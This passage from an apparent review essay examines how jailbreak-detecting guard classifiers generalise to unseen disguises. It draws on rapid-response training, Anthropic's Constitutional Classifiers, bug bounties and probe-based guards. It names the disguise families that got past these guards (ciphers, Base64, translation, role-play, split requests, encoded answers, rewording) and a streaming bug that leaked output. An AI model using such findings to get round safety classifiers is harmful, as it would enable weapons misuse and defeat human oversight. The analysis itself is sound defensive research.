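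A later experiment shows how well a guard can do by recognising disguises. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, and updated it on about 50 harmful examples of each of ten jailbreak types. For types that wrap the request in a fixed template, the guard typically reached its best recall after two examples. Base64 and translation into Zulu took longer. But when the researchers updated one guard on all ten types in turn, using every example, it flagged all 50 test prompts for each type, including Base64.

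GPT-2 is very unlikely to be able to decode Base64, so the guard had probably learned to flag the encoding itself. The updates contained no harmless prompts in the same disguises, so nothing discouraged this. Yang and colleagues checked that the guard's F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, but a guard that flags everything in Base64 would pass that check. A guard can therefore reach perfect recall on a disguise after a few dozen examples without being able to read the disguised request. Llama Guard 2, which is about 60 times larger, may not have learned in the same way, but Peng and colleagues' test would not detect this if it had.

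Another weakness of the comparison with regular expressions is that it changes both the type of classifier and its prior training, since Meta had already trained Llama Guard 2 to detect harmful content. The few-shot guard, whose weights stayed fixed, also had a smaller drop in performance on the new variants than the regular expressions and the embedding classifier. The two defences with the smallest drops both rely on Llama Guard 2, which suggests that some of the transfer comes from Meta's earlier training, before the model was given any examples of the six strategies.

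That earlier knowledge does not seem to be enough on its own. Yang and colleagues applied three disguises that they considered new to Llama Guard to 100 harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter version of the guard flagged 72% of the plain requests, 50% when a template split the request into pieces, 20% when a piece of program code contained it, and 12% when it was in Base64. Further training clearly helps with such disguises, perhaps because the guard learns to apply its knowledge of harm to unfamiliar text, or because it learns that the disguises are suspicious.

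Peng and colleagues did not include a comparison with a guard trained on the same harmful requests without any disguise, which would help to tell these apart. Their condition without imitations doesn't serve this purpose because its training examples were disguised.

### Unfaithful imitations and stronger imitators

Many of the imitations were wrong. Peng and colleagues asked for a cipher attack about hacking into a secure network. The result was correctly written in ASCII codes, but it decoded to a muddled question about ensuring secure access to a network. An imitation of Skeleton Key was supposed to ask for a bomb made from household items but asked for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Even an imitation that Peng and colleagues present as faithful seems to be wrong, since its listed topic is identity theft but its text concerns suicide.

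The size of the training sets suggests that the researchers kept nearly all of these attempts. Six strategies with 1,000 attempts each would give 6,000 imitations, and the training sets for Llama and Mistral contained about 6,000 jailbreaks and imitations in total. An imitation that has lost its harmful request is still labeled harmful, so the guard learns to flag a harmless question because it is in code, a mistake that a guard with a concept of harm should avoid.

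Peng and colleagues also tested whether a more capable imitator would help, using models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and again one example per strategy. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the fine-tuned guard's attack success rate by about 40%, though not steadily. The other defences hardly benefited. By comparison, increasing the number of imitations from zero to 1,000 lowered the guard's rate by nearly 90%.

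The researchers suggest several reasons why capability had so little effect. For example, a stronger model's safety training may be harder to bypass, or its imitations may be less varied. Another possibility is that the guard mostly learned the form of the attacks. An imitation in the right format would then be useful even if its content made no sense, and a model that wrote more accurate content would add little. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not measure how faithful each model's imitations were or train a guard only on faithful ones.

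Faithfulness probably matters more when the model writing the synthetic examples cannot produce the attack's disguise at all. Sangfor's pipeline, which does check its synthetic examples, dealt with 14 of 15 new threats over two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues explain that the models writing the examples were weak in such languages, so the examples were worse. The same could happen with an unusual cipher.

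### The threshold and harmless traffic

After fine-tuning the guard, Peng and colleagues reset its threshold so that the whole system would refuse as many harmless queries as before. This is a sensible precaution, but they chose the threshold on the training set. A guard usually gives lower scores to harmless queries it has trained on than to new ones, so the threshold may be too low and block more new harmless queries than intended. A lower threshold also makes attacks easier to catch.

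All five defences slightly increased refusals on WildChat, and the fine-tuned guard increased them least. Peng and colleagues infer that fine-tuning helped the guard distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary queries rather than merely making it stricter. They caution that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so part of the improvement may come from getting used to that dataset. A company whose customers write in a different style might see more false positives.

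The defences also had different refusal rates, so the guard and the regular expressions were not compared at a common false-positive rate. This probably does not explain the guard's advantage, since the guard had both the lowest attack success and the smallest increase in refusals.

A bigger problem is that WildChat contains few disguised requests. Its creators also filtered out inappropriate material, which probably removed many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The guard might respond very differently to someone who asks for help with a screenplay or sends a friendly message in Morse code than to the average WildChat user. The test doesn't measure the false-positive rate for such people, so the 93.6% could come from a guard that recognises harmful requests in new disguises or from one that flags nearly anything unusual.

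### Attackers who respond to the guard

The new variants simulate an attacker who changes a known jailbreak to get around an updated defence. However, Peng and colleagues chose the changes in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would adjust them to what the retrained guard missed. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks to exploit it, and call for further research. They also point out that rapid response suits misuse in which each failure does little damage, because the developer must observe a jailbreak before the guard can learn from it.

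Jailbreaks change even without deliberate attacks on a particular guard. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on one month of data eventually became ineffective as jailbreaks evolved. Regular retraining was more accurate, but it relied on techniques staying somewhat consistent over time, so the researchers also designed a method to monitor for radically new jailbreaks. This method was less accurate on familiar ones. The results support Peng and colleagues' case for frequent updates and show why success on new variants is not enough.

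*DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard continuously on jailbreaks from an automated attacker that evolves alongside it. The guard achieved an average recall of 95.0% across nine safety benchmarks, higher than any guard it was compared with. The automated attacker is closer to an adaptive adversary than a fixed set of variants is, but it is part of the training system. High recall on benchmarks does not show how the guard would perform against a person who tries something the automated attacker never would.

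Anthropic's 2025 report on the safeguards for its more capable models lists "a range of rapid response options" for dealing with jailbreaks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) identifies Peng and colleagues' framework as part of those safeguards and shows that attackers can tamper with the synthetic training data it produces.

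## Transformations withheld from training in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Peng and colleagues tested only attack strategies that had also supplied training examples. In January 2025, Anthropic published an evaluation that removes some of this overlap. Sharma and colleagues trained an input classifier and an output classifier on disguised requests and answers about chemical weapons, then tested them on thousands of jailbreak attempts, many of which used transformations absent from training. The guarded chatbot blocked about 95% of the attempts. That figure is for both classifiers and the chatbot together, so it is a poor measure of how well the input classifier detects a request in a new disguise.

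### From written rules to disguised examples

The pipeline starts with written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. They list forbidden topics, such as obtaining or producing the most tightly restricted chemicals, and a much longer set of permitted ones. The permitted topics include ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products, and everyday requests, such as planning a workout. They also include harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to counterfeit money. A guard that flagged anything malicious would therefore misclassify many of its training examples. The guard has to learn a specific category of harm, which is narrower than the general concept in the augmentation and pretraining hypotheses.

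A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse writes requests on each topic, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers then transform this material by translating it, paraphrasing it, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot), applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining these methods. They also add a fixed pool of harmless requests and answers from contractors.

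Both classifiers started from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The input classifier reads the prompt inside a template and predicts the words that complete a verdict on it. The template includes a warning that a harmful request may be buried in innocent text, presented as fiction or expressed in code words. The template can therefore cover a disguise that is missing from the training examples.

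An earlier prototype had also trained on attacks from an automated attacker. Sharma and colleagues found that adding such attacks without careful filtering made the classifiers worse, because many did not get an answer to the intended question. Peng and colleagues' imitations, by contrast, improved their guard even though many no longer contained the harmful request. One possible reason is that Anthropic's classifiers already had plenty of accurate examples, so flawed ones added less. The classifiers in the held-out test trained on no automated attacks. The harmless questions meant to balance those attacks were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels noisy.

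### Building the held-out attacks

The test set consists of ten questions about chemical weapons, disguised in a very large number of ways. Sharma and colleagues disguised them with jailbreak primitives, small operations that each change a prompt in one way and can be chained together. They took the primitives from published attacks, weaknesses that Anthropic's testers found in prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewording by a model.

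Chaining several operations can garble a question until it no longer asks for anything harmful. To catch such cases, the researchers gave each disguised prompt to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without training to refuse, and checked whether the answer still matched its answers to the plain question. A model first listed the technical points that recurred across five answers to the plain question and grouped them by topic. The answer to the disguised prompt then had to cover at least

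max(2, ⌈α/4⌉)

of these topics, where α is the average number that an answer to the plain question covers. If α is 8, two topics are enough, although a model also had to judge the coverage sufficient. The researchers discarded prompts that failed.

This filter addresses the main flaw in Peng and colleagues' imitations, at least for the test data. It also shows that a capable model can decode the transformed text, although the guard, Haiku, may still fail to because it is smaller than Sonnet.

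Some of the remaining prompts used the same transformations as the training data, so Sharma and colleagues separated out 5,681 attempts whose primitives and transformations were absent from the training augmentation. These include entirely novel jailbreaks and attacks designed to get past guards.

The published error bars are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if every prompt were independent. The thousands of attempts come from only ten underlying questions, with about 570 disguised versions of each, made using an unstated number of transformations.

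### The score of the whole system

The guarded chatbot was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's announcement, 86% of the attempts succeeded when the chatbot had only its own safety training, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that the chatbot alone would have answered. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

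The classifiers produced few false positives on ordinary traffic. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic describes this increase as not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

It is not entirely clear which prompts the 95% covers. Sharma and colleagues refer to held-out attempts, while the announcement refers to 10,000 generated prompts, which may include attempts with familiar transformations. Suppose the 4.4% success rate applies to all 10,000 prompts, including the 5,681 held-out attempts, and all of the roughly 440 successes came from the held-out attempts. Even then, the success rate on the held-out attempts would be 7.7%, so the system would have blocked about 92% of them.

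The test also scored complete answers, whereas the deployed output classifier has to stop an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. To check whether it acts early enough, Sharma and colleagues cut off each of 10,000 answers where the classifier's score first passed the threshold. A model judged that 117 of the shortened answers (about 1.2%) already contained enough to be harmful, which means the classifier acted too late.

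The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a guard, prompted with written instructions. One version gave a verdict directly, another reasoned step by step first, and a third received 32 examples from the training set. All three let more attacks through than the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers and added more refusals on Claude.ai traffic. The larger model's existing knowledge of harm and a description of likely disguises were therefore not enough to match fine-tuning on this task.

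This is some evidence against the pretraining hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. Fine-tuning also taught the Haiku classifiers exactly which chemistry Anthropic forbids, and they could have learned that from undisguised requests. Sharma and colleagues do not report results for a guard fine-tuned on the same requests without transformations.

### Why the output classifier did better on unfamiliar attacks

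Sharma and colleagues also measured each classifier separately. The input classifier's recall was lower on the held-out attempts than on those with familiar transformations, as one would expect, but the output classifier's recall was higher.

They offer two explanations. The first is that the held-out set was new only to the input classifier. They had withheld ways of rewriting prompts, but the output classifier classifies only the answer, and an unfamiliar role-play prompt may well produce a familiar kind of answer about chemistry. There was therefore no particular reason for the held-out set to be harder for the output classifier.

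That explains why its recall might not fall, but not why it rose. The researchers' second explanation, a hypothesis based on preliminary experiments, is that the held-out set contained more jailbreaks that damaged Claude's ability to answer well. Claude has to decode a strange prompt, and perhaps keep up an odd format, while answering a difficult technical question. The resulting answers may have looked more suspicious and so been easier to detect.

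The filter's low threshold makes the second explanation more plausible. An answer could pass by covering about a quarter of the usual topics, so a badly degraded answer could stay in the test set. The output classifier's successes would then include blocking answers of limited use to an attacker.

It would be risky to rely on this in deployment. In their work on the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another reduced it to 49%. They conclude from the difference that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less. If the output classifier detects jailbreaks by their degraded answers, its recall should be lower on those attacks.

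The output classifier's contribution means that the system's score says little about the input classifier alone. Let a be the input classifier's recall on attacks that the chatbot would answer, and let b be the output classifier's recall on those that the input classifier misses. The share of these attacks that gets through is (1 − a)(1 − b). From the reported success rates, this share is 4.4/86, or about 5.1%. Very different values of a fit that result:

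| Output classifier's recall on attacks that the input classifier missed | Input classifier's recall that would give the same system score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 49% |

These combinations are hypothetical, and the input classifier may well be near the top of the range. The researchers do report the classifiers' separate effects for the earlier prototype, which outside attackers had tested in a bug bounty. On a sample of those attackers' prompts, the input classifier alone reduced the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. But the prototype was much stricter, and it was tested on prompts from people rather than withheld transformations.

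The whole system's score is the right one for a company deciding whether to deploy a chatbot. Using an output classifier is also reasonable, because attackers have less control over the answer than over the prompt. The separate results for the input classifier are more useful for finding out what a guard learns from augmentation.

### Model size, training data and the number of transformations

Sharma and colleagues ran three scaling experiments, measuring recall under fixed limits on false positives. They plot the results as curves, so this section gives only the direction of each trend.

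In the first experiment, Anthropic trained classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data. Recall rose consistently with size, and larger input classifiers had smaller generalization gaps. This result is the most direct evidence in the evaluation that some guards generalize to new transformations better than others, because it concerns the input classifier alone and the training data did not vary.

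The pretraining hypothesis can explain why the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks is narrower for larger models. A larger model can decode more transformations and probably represents chemistry in more detail, so a label learned on familiar transformations generalizes to more unfamiliar ones. The augmentation hypothesis is compatible with the same result, since a larger model may also learn more from varied training examples. Part of the narrowing could also arise because recall cannot exceed 100%. When a better classifier has little room to improve on familiar attacks, any improvement on unfamiliar ones narrows the gap.

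A follow-up study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, provides further evidence that the base model matters. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained input classifiers for biological weapons on about 70,000 prompts from an early version of the same pipeline. They compared a large model in which they retrained only one layer with a fully retrained model that takes about a quarter as much compute to run. The two performed about equally well on a test set of disguised questions and prompts from human attackers. On data like the training set, however, the large model had a much higher loss (a measure of prediction error), similar to that of much smaller models that did far worse on the test set.

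Cunningham, Peng and colleagues infer that building on a larger model improves generalization in a way that is not visible in the training data. They also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, but found no clear improvement from retraining more layers. If a guard had to construct a new concept of harm from its augmented examples, one might expect retraining more layers to help. The result fits better with the idea that the large model already has most of the useful features and that training mainly selects them.

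This evidence is limited because the test set mixed familiar and withheld transformations, so the results do not show the difference in performance between the two. The comparison also uses two different measures. Loss penalises a classifier for overconfidence or underconfidence, whereas the test score depends only on how well the classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A poorly calibrated classifier could therefore have a high loss and still rank prompts well. Finally, every version, including the one with a single retrained layer, was trained on disguised requests, so the results do not show how well training on plain requests would have worked.

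In their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on different amounts of data, and more data substantially improved recall. Joshi and He had found that collecting more edited examples soon stopped being worthwhile, but their edits were narrow. Anthropic's pipeline keeps producing new requests and new combinations of transformations, so more data also means more variety, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

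The third experiment comes closest to testing the augmentation hypothesis. Recall generally rose as the researchers increased the number of transformations in the training data. They ran this experiment with a quarter of the full training data, so the improvement doesn't appear to come just from adding more examples. This result matches Joshi and He's finding that more types of edit helped even when the size of the training set stayed constant.

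As in the image experiments, however, variety may help only because some training transformations then resemble those in the test, not because the guard learns to ignore form. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how closely each added transformation resembles those in the test, and check whether recall also improves on test transformations that resemble nothing in training.

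### How independent the held-out set was

The withheld transformations could closely resemble the ones used in training. Sharma and colleagues credit two of their team with a single library of composable jailbreak transformations for both data augmentation and evaluation. Splitting one library into training and test sets keeps the exact transformations separate, but both sets still reflect the same people's ideas about what a jailbreak looks like. Fomin's objection to drawing training and test prompts from the same datasets applies here, though less strongly.

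The researchers do not list the withheld transformations, presumably for the security reasons they give for omitting other details, so readers cannot tell whether the test withheld whole attack families or only some members of each. If the training data contained one substitution cipher and the test another, the result would be close to Peng and colleagues' test on new variants. If the training data contained no ciphers at all, the result would be much stronger evidence of generalization. The first case seems more likely for ciphers, especially since Anthropic's classifiers learned to flag attempts to teach the chatbot any code, whatever the message. The withheld set probably includes both new variants and new families, and a single average cannot show how the classifiers did on each.

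Sharma and colleagues don't say whether the jailbreak dataset they used to choose thresholds for the two classifiers excluded the held-out attempts. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair with the highest recall on that dataset, subject to three limits on false positives. One was the 5% limit on single-turn WildChat queries. The other two limited how far the system's refusal rate could exceed the unguarded chatbot's, to 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat queries and 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts for measuring excessive refusals.

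If the held-out attempts were included when the researchers set the classifiers' thresholds, the test influenced the system. Within the false-positive limits, the important remaining choice is how to divide the permitted mistakes between the input and output classifiers. The output classifier did unusually well on the held-out attempts, so including them would favour a stricter output classifier and a more lenient input classifier. A developer facing a new attack could not make that adjustment. The effect on the 95% figure is probably small, since the researchers were choosing only two thresholds and had thousands of prompts to base them on.

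A less visible influence, the use of test results to guide design, may matter more. Sharma and colleagues advise other developers to build evaluation sets reliable enough for "hill climbing", which means repeatedly changing a system to raise its score, and to update the constitution when evaluations reveal weaknesses. This is sensible engineering, but a test set used this way gradually stops being a test on unseen attacks, even if none of its prompts enters the training data. The researchers had already changed the constitution, the training settings and the range of transformations between the prototype and the version they tested. They do not say whether results on the held-out attempts informed any of these changes.

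### Chemistry as a cue, and the value of harmless examples

The domain may also have made generalization easier. A guard that looks only for chemical weapons can use technical chemistry vocabulary as a cue, and much of that vocabulary remains when a request is framed as role-play or the system prompt changes. Such a guard would do well on many new disguises without needing a list of them or needing to understand whether a request was harmful.

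The classifiers' false positives suggest that they responded partly to topic. They flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder scientific questions. Of 1,000 chemistry-related WildChat queries, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. These were plain questions, so unfamiliar transformations cannot explain the errors.

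Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry and expect it to improve with scale. Larger classifiers did generally flag fewer of these questions at the same recall. However, the researchers compared them at only 20% recall, far below what a working guard needs, so the improvement could be quite different at a realistic threshold. A guard that covers many kinds of harm, like Sangfor's, also can't rely on a single technical vocabulary. The 95% may therefore overstate how well such a guard would handle new transformations.

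The classifiers worked best when they started from Haiku after pretraining alone. Starting from the version with safety training reduced performance, and the researchers suggest this was probably because that version had already learned a different boundary. For example, it might treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution forbids only discussion connected with chemical weapons. The earlier safety training apparently made it harder for the classifier to learn the constitution's specific definition of harm.

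The classifiers learned much of that boundary from the harmless half of the synthetic data. When Sharma and colleagues removed that half and kept only the fixed pool of harmless material, performance dropped sharply. Including the synthetic harmless data improved robustness by over 40%.

Harmless examples help a guard catch attacks because of how developers set the threshold. Under a cap on false positives, the harmless requests with the highest scores determine how low the threshold can go. If training lowers those scores, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more harmful prompts, even if the scores of the harmful prompts stay the same. A guard's recall on a new disguise therefore depends partly on how it scores undisguised harmless requests.

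The researchers then removed the groups of topics labeled harmless one at a time: ordinary chemistry, harmful requests outside chemistry, and everyday requests. Each removal reduced performance, particularly for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. The guards apparently needed several kinds of examples that they should not flag. Harmless chemistry makes them less likely to flag the whole subject, while harmful requests about other subjects make them less likely to flag malicious intent in general.

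Removing all the synthetic harmless data may have had a large effect for another reason. The pipeline transforms harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so the removal eliminated disguised harmless requests along with the near misses. Without them, the guards could learn to treat a disguise, or just the style of model-written text, as a sign of harm. Training on the same harmless topics without disguises would show how much of the improvement came from learning which chemistry is forbidden and how much from learning that disguised requests can be harmless.

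## People inventing attacks against classifiers trained on synthetic data

Anthropic's automated test measured how often its system blocked withheld disguises on average, but an attacker needs only one disguise to work. If 4.4% of attempts get through, as in that test, and someone tries 50 independent disguises, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.044)⁵⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower. But an attacker also learns from each refusal and can reuse a disguise that works.

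Results on other defences suggest that newly invented attacks matter a great deal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's efforts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes similar evidence that attackers who adapted to a defence's design got past a broad set of recent defences more than 90% of the time.

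*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller difference for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50% against defences that did well against fixed attacks. Part of this increase comes from the choice of cases, because the adaptive test used only 40, all from a subset already known to be vulnerable, while the fixed test used 420. The paper also found that training on generated attacks still left defences brittle when those attacks covered too few strategies, which is the main worry about synthetic augmentation.

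### The bug bounty on the prototype

Before their automated test, Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 actively participated, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. They had ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered.

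These attackers had more help than most because they knew the system's architecture and, for most of the programme, could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try again. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent over 3,000 hours in total. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, but it relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours and may be too high.

A model graded each answer against the same kind of checklist as in the automated test. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five, though the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report that seemed universal at first had exploited a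 bug that let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a jailbreak would still reveal concerning gaps if it worked on only some of the questions. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. That is a reasonable way to assess the danger, but partial successes are more informative for studying generalization. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so the choice of questions strongly affects how robust a guard appears.

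The more serious problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. To get through, an attack had to get a lower suspicion score from the classifiers than nearly half of ordinary conversations. No company could run a general chatbot with that refusal rate, so the result does not carry over to a threshold that a company could use.

Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by running a sample of the participants' prompts against improved classifiers, which were trained for the same domain and refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. But the participants had developed those prompts against the prototype, and nobody had looked for weak points in the new classifiers. This made the replay a fixed test rather than an adaptive one, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not be fully representative.

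### Rewording a question or asking a different one

Two strategies stood out among the highest-scoring reports: rewording a harmful question so that it seemed innocuous, and getting the chatbot to write very long answers, which earned points by covering a lot of material. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks such as many-shot jailbreaking. Those techniques leave the harmful request explicit, and Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attacks generated from descriptions of known techniques. Their absence is therefore mainly evidence of how the classifiers handle familiar attack styles.

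The successful rewording is harder to interpret. If the reworded question still asks for the same thing, it is a paraphrase, and the guard has failed on a transformation that should be among the easiest to handle. If the rewording changes what the question asks for, the guard may have been right to let it through.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attackers mostly exploited the grading and not the classifiers, and there is some evidence for this. When they gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% got an answer with half the usual detail. They think the figure was so low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions. They also believe that many answers with fairly high scores were much less useful than the unguarded model's.

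That may overstate how well the classifiers work. The 16% figure comes from a random sample of prompts, most of which failed, whereas the reports with the highest scores had been selected for success. The answer to a question about a harmless process can also largely overlap with the answer to a question about a harmful one. In such cases there may be nothing in the wording that distinguishes a disguised request from an innocent one, so a guard can block one only by blocking the other.

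The synthetic training data has the same difficulty, since an attacker has good reason to look for rewordings where the label inherited from the original request is doubtful. An expert would have to judge whether each answer helps with the original task to determine whether the guard failed, and the rubric's overlap score is a poor substitute for that judgment.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

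Anthropic then let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. This time the test had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past at least one question, and that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. In total, 13,960 users tried the demonstration.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It judged another to be borderline because the participant had to feed in parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but not with a single strategy that met Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak.

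The most successful strategies included ciphers and encodings, role-play, innocuous substitutes for harmful words, and prompt injection. None of these is a new kind of attack, and Anthropic had already trained its classifiers on similar techniques, so the attackers seem to have succeeded by finding weak points within familiar attack families. A small generalization gap would have offered little protection, since it describes the guard's average performance and the attackers were looking for its worst case.

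Two features made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone planning real harm could learn this only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in deployment it could have retrained them after the first success. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that correcting them would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

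The difference in strictness is a plausible reason why the prototype withstood attack and the demonstration system did not, but the feedback, the questions and the number of attackers also differed.

### Judging the prompt and answer together

By January 2026, Anthropic had rebuilt the system. Cunningham and colleagues name two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a question into pieces, or they could have the answer disguised. Both attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers, because each classifier saw only half of an exchange and the harm was apparent only when both halves were read together.

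The replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the prompt first and then rechecks the conversation as the answer grows. Split requests often become detectable at this stage, because the chatbot tends to reassemble the pieces in a form that resembles the ciphers in the training data. Cunningham and colleagues did no special training for this. They took an ordinary input classifier, trained on synthetic data, and let it read the answer too. Some of what it had learned about disguised prompts evidently applied to disguised answers, although the list hypothesis would also predict success on answers that resemble known ciphers.

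Cunningham and colleagues tested this design and two successors that use less compute in further bounties, which had eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They count a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack gets answers to more than five of the questions with half the detail the unguarded model gives.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
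|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

These systems refused very little ordinary traffic, so the results are far more relevant to deployment than those from the prototype. People still found universal jailbreaks at these thresholds. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and participants estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same but took 100 hours. Outside the bounty, experts also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

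The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the exchange classifier were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, it would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The last system had a single vulnerability, so its true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate observed for the first system. The guarded chatbots, some of the questions and the rewards also changed between rounds. The improvement is probably real, since all three newer systems did better, but its size is uncertain.

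### A test set from attackers kept out of training

Bounties are slow, so Cunningham and colleagues compared designs on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, all by people whose attacks had never been used to train the classifiers. Holding out attackers is a useful alternative to holding out transformations, because one person's attempts tend to share habits that a random split would put in both the training and test sets. It doesn't ensure that the test set contains new attack families, since different people often use the same published techniques.

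A linear probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed when every guard's refusal rate on WildChat was capped at 0.1%. It did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and nearly as well as the larger one, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so some of its recall may come from reacting to scientific subject matter.

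Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked much better than using either alone, while combining the two fine-tuned classifiers helped only modestly. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how similarly the guards in each pair ranked the attacks. The rankings of the probe and the larger classifier were less similar than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers, so their errors were more independent and each was more likely to catch an attack that the other missed.

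The probe and the classifiers trained on the same kind of synthetic examples but learned partly different signals, so the examples alone do not determine what a guard learns. The probe may also have an advantage with disguises that are hard to decode, because it reads the activations of the chatbot that is working out the request, while a separate guard has to decode the request by itself.

The result could partly reflect how the test set was made. The people who wrote these attacks were probably facing fine-tuned classifiers, and would have kept refining whatever those classifiers missed. That would make similar classifiers look worse relative to the probe. Anthropic also argues that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than text, but attacks written before the probe existed can't test this. The bounty on the final system is a better test. Participants found one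 vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and recommend regular testing by human attackers.

### The same approach applied to hacking requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes cybersecurity guards that follow the design of the constitutional classifiers. Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, rewrote them to mimic the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added attacks from automated attackers.

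A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, representing roughly 1,000 hours of work. It produced no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both involved simpler tasks with legitimate uses and depended partly on rewording the specific question, much as in the first bounty. Participants could not easily automate their search because they had no direct programming access to the model and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. They also attacked a slightly different system, built around Claude Opus 4.8.

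The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had more success against Fable 5's own guards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but they could not reliably complete long tasks before the model's release. The institute cautions that these results were interim and the time taken doesn't measure how robust the guards are.

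Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its default guards. The 5% may understate how well an unfamiliar attacker would do, because Anthropic developed this attacker as part of its work on improving the classifiers and trained them partly on attacks from internal automated attackers.

The guards' strictness also complicates these results. Anthropic explains in a later post that it gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, meaning the guards deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. The same post proposes a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks on four factors, including breadth, so a narrow jailbreak can still count as serious if it provides enough help.

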